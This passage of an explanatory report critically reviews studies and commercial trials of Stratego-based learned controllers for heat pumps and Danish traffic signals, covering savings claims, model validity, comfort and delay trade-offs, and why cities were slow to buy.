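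Another possible explanation is that, if the simulation used the published constants, a sizable part of the saving could be an artifact of how they were fitted. The published effect of hot water on the floor (*k*₅ in the equations above) is practically zero for apartments 3 and 5, at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻²², compared with 0.015 for apartment 1. With these values, turning down the heat in apartments 3 and 5 has almost no effect on their modelled temperature. Together they account for 45% of the reduction in heat delivered to the six apartments.

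The model's age is also a concern. The study describes no fit after March 2022, and by January 2023 five of the six apartment models had exceeded the 1°C limit. Hasrat and colleagues do not report comparing the simulated baseline with the heat use that the building's meters recorded during the simulated week, which would be a simple check.

The simulation also leaves out the higher efficiency of modern heat pumps at partial power. This omission could favor the learned controller, which tends to concentrate consumption in cheap hours. Raising the error in the weather forecast from 1°C to as much as 4°C reduced the saving by only 0.5% to 1%.

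### Comfort as a price

None of these heating studies computed a safe strategy. They treated discomfort only as a penalty in the learning goal. At a comfort weight of 0.1, the apartment controller spent 96% less than bang-bang control but caused two and a half times as much discomfort.

This approach is reasonable for most homes, because a slightly cold evening does little harm. A firm limit, such as never below 18°C, would need Stratego's safety computation and a model with reliable error bounds. A fitted model that can be off by more than 1°C after six weeks does not have such bounds.

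Trading comfort for savings is harder to defend when several households share a heating system. The residents' average target temperatures ranged from 17.1 to 20.7°C, but the score combines all six apartments into one number. In the simulated week, the learned controller delivered about 10% less heat than weather compensation to apartments 2 and 6, and 43% to 51% less to the other four. The combined score does not show whether some residents were colder so that everyone could save.

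### From the virtual house to customers' homes

In 2023, someone setting up the controller in a new building still had to enter which walls the rooms share, collect a week of data and adjust the Stratego model. Hasrat and colleagues thought all of this could be automated.

Peter Gjøl Jensen, who worked on all the heat-pump studies, has since founded the company CEDAR to sell the technology (Witten, 2025, *Hot idea*). According to the apartment study, CEDAR has installed an enhanced version in multiple real homes. It runs on a small computer similar to a Raspberry Pi. Setup costs about 2,200 DKK and the sensors another 1,000 DKK, and the company projects savings of 2,000 to 5,000 DKK a year. The study gives a payback time of one to two years but does not mention a subscription fee, although Aalborg University describes the product as subscription-based.

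The university cites "preliminary results" of up to 50% lower costs, and Ingeniøren's *AI-Optimized heat pumps* (2025), which announces a talk by Jensen and his colleague Jiří Srba, also advertises up to 50%. In a project sheet, the Danish Technological Institute gives savings of up to 30% to 40% on virtual houses compared with a "naive controller", plus another 11 percentage points with setbacks and target bands. The institute lists validating the laboratory results as a goal.

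CEDAR does not seem to have published measured savings from its customers' homes. A different predictive controller cut the heat pump's electricity costs by 11.5% during a full season of real operation, 2024–2025, in a 20-apartment building in Neuchâtel, Switzerland. That building also had solar panels, so the figure is not directly comparable.

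## Traffic signals: simulations, street trials and commercial use

Denmark has about 2,800 intersections with traffic signals, and the Danish Road Directorate estimates that congestion at them costs DKK 14 billion a year. Some signals follow a fixed timetable, while others respond to induction loops, wires in the road surface that detect a car only as it passes over them. Many cities now use radar, which can follow every car on its way to the stop line. But Færgemand, Eriksen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Optimering af signalstyring i realtid* that most installations convert the radar data into virtual loops and discard the rest.

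Larsen's group built a controller in which Stratego synthesizes strategies online, using radar estimates of when each car will reach the stop line. In 2017 it computed a new strategy every 5 to 8 seconds, and later versions do so every second.

### Two queues and a clock

*Controlling Signalized Intersections using Machine Learning* (Eriksen, Lahrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with two one-way roads that cross. Four cars coming from the east and two from the south are waiting. On average, one car per second arrives on each road. A green light clears four cars per second from the east or five from the south.

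The timed automaton for the signal has a clock, *x*, that restarts whenever the lights change. The condition *x* ≥ 4 on that change means the controller can switch only after four seconds of green. Replacing it with *x* = 4 turns the model into a fixed timer that switches every four seconds, however long the queues are. In simulation, the total queue length summed over 100 seconds was 1411 with the fixed timer and 829 with the learned strategy, a 41% reduction. The learned strategy tended to switch when a queue had emptied.

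### One intersection in Køge

The 2017 study simulated an intersection in Køge, south of Copenhagen, with passenger cars only. Eriksen and colleagues compared Stratego with a fixed timer and with a controller that extends the green when cars cross induction loops:

| Traffic | Fixed timer | Induction loops | Stratego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 38 | 37 | 13 |
| Medium | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Light | 7 | 6 | 8 |

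*Mean simulated delay per car, in seconds*

Stratego's large gain in heavy traffic comes entirely from one of the two roads. Cars on that road's two approaches waited an average of 89 and 169 seconds with the loop controller, compared with 25 and 28 seconds with Stratego. The loop controller did slightly better on the other road, where it was programmed to return to green whenever it could. On the first road, it did worse than even the fixed timer. The traffic was also close to the intersection's capacity, where small differences in green time produce very long queues. A better-tuned loop controller might have removed much of Stratego's advantage.

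Stratego performed worst of the three in light traffic, which Eriksen and colleagues list as a problem for future work. A controller that can act only every few seconds probably wastes time when cars arrive one by one.

### Four intersections on Hobrovej

The next study used Hobrovej, a main road into Aalborg that carries 20,000 to 30,000 vehicles a day. The researchers simulated the morning peak from 7 to 9 in VISSIM, a standard traffic simulator, using counts from the real intersections. The baseline was the existing control, which coordinated three of the four intersections in a "green wave" and let the fourth respond to traffic. Each Stratego controller received the estimated arrival time of every car within 200 meters and minimized total delay at its own intersection, without communicating with the others.

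In the simulations, delay fell by 27–54%, queues by 42–64% and fuel consumption by 19–28%. Mean delay fell most at Ny Kærvej, from 20.1 to 9.3 seconds per car. Two of the other intersections had little delay to begin with, so reductions of 30% and 49% saved only about two seconds per car.

Cars also got through the whole stretch faster, although the signals were no longer coordinated. Average speed rose from 34.3 to 42.3 km/h northbound and from 37.7 to 42.7 km/h southbound, which cut travel times by about 19% and 12%. Færgemand and colleagues report cuts of 23% and 13%, but those are the increases in speed. The 2020 paper gives 29% and 16%, perhaps from a different set of runs.

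According to the 2020 paper, drivers on the side roads were not worse off, but there is a counterexample in the longer Danish version. At Søndre Skovvej, the 267 drivers coming from the side road waited five to six seconds longer than before, about a quarter more, while most of the other 4,200 drivers saved a little time. A controller that minimizes total delay will make side-road drivers wait longer to save time for the others whenever the side road is quiet enough.

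### The six-second rule

Danish regulations require a green light to last at least 6 seconds, or 4 for arrow signals. Færgemand and colleagues did not include this rule in the Hobrovej simulation. On one side road, Provstejorden, half of the greens were shorter than 6 seconds because only one or two cars had triggered them. On Hobrovej, more than 40% of the greens lasted longer than the existing controller allowed.

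Adding the rule would have been easy, since it takes one clock condition like the one in the two-queue example. Its effect on the gain is harder to predict, because longer greens on Provstejorden would delay traffic on Hobrovej, but the controller would switch to the side road less often.

The simulation also left out pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians need much longer than 6 seconds to cross a main road, so including them would limit the controller's use of short greens. Færgemand and colleagues think the gain could be larger or smaller. They named real traffic as the next test, and asked how much of the effect would disappear once the controller had to follow minimum and maximum green times and a fixed order of phases.

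### Rerouting cars

Larsen and his colleagues also tried rerouting cars. In *Online and Proactive Vehicle Rerouting with Uppaal Stratego*, Bilgram, Ernstsen and colleagues (2021) simulated an invented network of 25 intersections in which 90% of drivers accepted a suggested detour. Mean travel time was up to 31% lower than with the same default signals and no rerouting, or 70% lower when some roads were closed. The 70% figure is based on three runs per scenario.

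The same experiments included a version of the 2017 signal controller. Compared with the default signals, the controller without rerouting cut travel time by about 20% at the lowest traffic load but increased it by 15% at the highest. Bilgram and colleagues suspected a bug but did not find one. The longest run took about 25 days to compute, so the combined system was far from ready for live use.

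### On the street in Vejle

Larsen and three of the other researchers, Andreas Berre Eriksen, Harry Lahrmann and Jakob Haahr Taankvist, founded Advanced Traffic Systems (ATS) to sell signal control based on this work. Eriksen became chief executive. Nearly all the published street results come from the company or the university.

The first test was at a large intersection in Vejle, where Bredstenvej meets Skibetvej. Aalborg University's *AAU spin-out makes traffic run smoothly* (2020) reports 18% less delay. Advanced Traffic Systems' *Data Dreven Trafikstyring*, a set of slides by the investor and board member Svend Tøfting, credits the evaluation to the consultancy COWI and reports that waiting time fell by 16% in the morning and 13% in the afternoon. Queuing fell by 19% in the morning but rose by 5% in the afternoon, when there were also 4.5% more vehicles.

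Queues at a busy intersection normally grow faster than traffic does, so the afternoon queues are not a sign of failure. But COWI does not seem to have published its evaluation, so it is unclear how long the test ran or whether the waiting times were adjusted for traffic. COWI also employed Færgemand, lead author of the Danish Hobrovej paper, so its evaluation is less independent than it first appears.

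The slides also give the time saved per car at each hour of the day, based on GPS positions from 20,000 cars. The saving peaked at 5.6 seconds at around 3 p.m. and was slightly negative in the early morning and the evening. The plain average of the hourly figures from 5 a.m. to 7 p.m. is about 1.8 seconds. In the morning peak, traffic got faster in one direction and slower in the other, which Tøfting attributes to the priorities set for the intersection.

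### A day and a half in Aarhus

ATS's other Danish test site was the intersection of Grenåvej and Egå Havvej in Aarhus. Tøfting (2021) reports a 26% reduction in delay, apparently from this site, in *Anvendelse af i trafikplanlægningen*. By then he was writing for IntelliGO, which has the same test sites and dashboard as ATS and so seems to be the same system under a new name.

His method accounts for changes in traffic. For each 15-minute period, he plotted the number of cars against their average travel time over the last 100 meters before the stop line, then fitted one curve for the old control and one for the new. A car that doesn't stop covers that distance in 5.4 seconds, and any extra time counts as delay.

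But the data cover only a day and a half, and the method doesn't count waiting more than 100 meters from the stop line. In the Hobrovej simulation, queues on one approach reached about 200 meters under the existing control. The real gain in Aarhus would be larger than 26% if queues grew that long under the old control, and smaller if they did so under the new one.

At the Aarhus site, counting each bus and truck in one direction as ten cars to give them priority cut travel time in that direction by 7 to 10 seconds but increased it in the others.

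### Why the street gains are smaller

The street results of 13% to 26% are below the simulated range of 27% to 54%. No one has tested the same intersection both in simulation and on the street, so the reasons for the gap are partly guesswork, but several are likely.

In the simulation, the controller received the position of every car. According to Tøfting, a real radar detects 90% to 95% of cars at small intersections and 80% to 90% at large ones, missing the rest because other cars hide them. A real signal must also meet the legal minimum green time and serve pedestrians.

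The choice of place and time probably matters as much. The Hobrovej study covered only the morning peak, and its best result came from an intersection where the existing control was working poorly. ATS's own preliminary simulations, comparing its system with new traditional installations, also suggest this. Tøfting's slides show a clear advantage in waiting time when traffic is heavy from all sides or left turns vary a lot, but a minus sign when traffic is light or mostly in one direction. The Køge results also showed a large advantage in heavy traffic and none in light traffic.

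The measured improvement also depends on the older system it is compared with. On Christian X's Vej, another main road in Aarhus, travel time fell by more than 10% when the city replaced 21-year-old fixed timing at four intersections with ordinary radar control, according to DK Teknik og Miljø's *Radar i lyskryds giver bedre trafikflow*. A city that still has fixed timers could therefore get part of the benefit without machine learning.

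The slides give the benefit to society as DKK 2.5 million per intersection per year. This figure probably comes from the simulated estimate for Hobrovej, which was DKK 9.6 million for four intersections, or 2.4 million each. Savings of a second or two per car would be worth much less.

ATS advised customers to measure traffic under the old program for two weeks, then switch on the new control and measure again. Switching between the two on alternate days would be a better test, because weather, holidays and roadworks would affect both about equally.

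### What the box does

The product differs from the controller in the papers. ATS installs a small computer between the radar and the existing signal cabinet. Every second, the computer evaluates 1,000 to 3,000 possible signal plans for the next 20 to 25 seconds, picks the one with the lowest total travel time and carries out its first second. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of choices, mostly those that look best so far. The city can give extra weight to particular lanes, buses or bicycles.

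Aalborg University describes UPPAAL as the core of the technology, and Larsen lists tree search and reinforcement learning as ways to compute a signal strategy, but Stratego does not appear in the slides. The street trials are therefore good evidence for looking ahead with full radar data, and only indirect evidence for Stratego.

Two limits prevent very long waits. Once a set time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since a car requested green, its approach must get the next green. The current green then has a maximum length, such as 30 seconds. With those values, a driver should wait no more than about 90 seconds plus the changeover, unless several approaches are overdue at once.

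The cabinet most likely prevents conflicting directions from getting green at the same time. In the slides, the ATS system runs on top of the existing installation, and Eriksen describes the box as a computer that instructs the cabinet. Neither he nor Tøfting says which part would block an instruction to turn two conflicting lights green. If the cabinet does, a bad plan from the box can delay drivers but can't give conflicting directions green together.

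Signals can also cause accidents without showing conflicting greens, for example by changing when a driver is too close to stop comfortably. In 2020, Eriksen said the company needed to prove that the technology was reliable for traffic safety, though he did not expect this to be a problem. ATS had data to start doing so, because its radar log can be used to count cars that run a red light. Tøfting prints one recording in which three or four cars ran the light while cars from the side road were already moving. ATS does not seem to have published counts of cars running red lights from before and after the new control was introduced.

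### Why Danish cities did not buy

ATS asked DKK 50,000 per intersection for its box. If the benefit were DKK 2.5 million a year, it would cover that price in about a week. Yet few customers came. In *From AAU to Istanbul* (Witten 2025), Eriksen says of the Aarhus trial, "We expected our phones to be ringing off the hook." Sales may have been low partly because the municipality pays for the box while drivers get most of the benefit.

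Eriksen blames "a sea of obstacles" from the companies that supply signal cabinets, procurement rules that make it hard to spread new technology, and municipalities that would not or dared not challenge their usual suppliers. He is the seller, but a presentation on Aarhus municipality's purchasing, *Intelligente trafiksystemer kan fremmes med åbne standarder*, supports part of his account. It describes most signal installations as closed systems that leave the road authority dependent on one supplier for detectors and program changes for as long as the installation lasts.

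Aarhus challenged this in its latest tender by requiring an open communication protocol called OCIT and choosing two cabinet suppliers for four years, so that the city could combine equipment from different companies. Even then, anyone who wanted to make fuller use of the data had to add a separate unit wired to the cabinet's inputs and outputs. ATS sells roughly this kind of unit, so the city's approach left room for such a product but did not make it simple to install.

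Established suppliers were also building similar control into their own equipment. One of them, SWARCO, had a public subsidy of DKK 1.9 million for its version, according to Energiforskning.dk's *SmartAI*. In *AI-based Traffic Management*, SWARCO argues that the signal controller should process the raw sensor data itself, and warns that combining data from several sensors is complicated and takes detailed knowledge of the interfaces. In its system, the engineer enters the safety rules, including minimum green times and a table of conflicting directions, as settings in the controller.

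SWARCO's preliminary figure from two Danish intersections is a reduction in waiting time of more than 5% to 10%, even compared with newer traffic-responsive control. It reports larger gains from simulations of an intersection in Køge, which is not the one in the 2017 Stratego study. In a text published by ERTICO, a European network for transport technology, SWARCO gives these gains as 12% less delay in normal traffic and 47% less after drivers suddenly changed routes. The 47% is relative to a controller still tuned to the old routes, so a large gain was almost certain.

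SWARCO expected to have 10 to 20 of these controllers running in Denmark by the end of 2024. If it did, Danish cities were willing to let machine learning run their traffic signals, at least when the system came from a company that already supplied their signal cabinets.

### Istanbul and Baghdad

ATS reached the market through Intetra, a Turkish company known for road tolls, which invested in it. Intetra also makes its own signal controller, Primus, so it does not need another supplier's cabinet. In ITS International's *Intetra showcases TrafficTower traffic management platform* (2024), an Intetra engineer describes IntelliFlow, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works with Primus and uses full radar or camera data. IntelliFlow closely resembles ATS, though the engineer does not mention ATS.

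In November 2025, the ATS system was running in pilot projects at major intersections in five Turkish cities, including Istanbul, and in a trial in Baghdad. "We're finally starting our deployment journey," Eriksen told Witten, nearly seven years after the company began. Witten's article has no measurements of delay or safety from any of the six cities.
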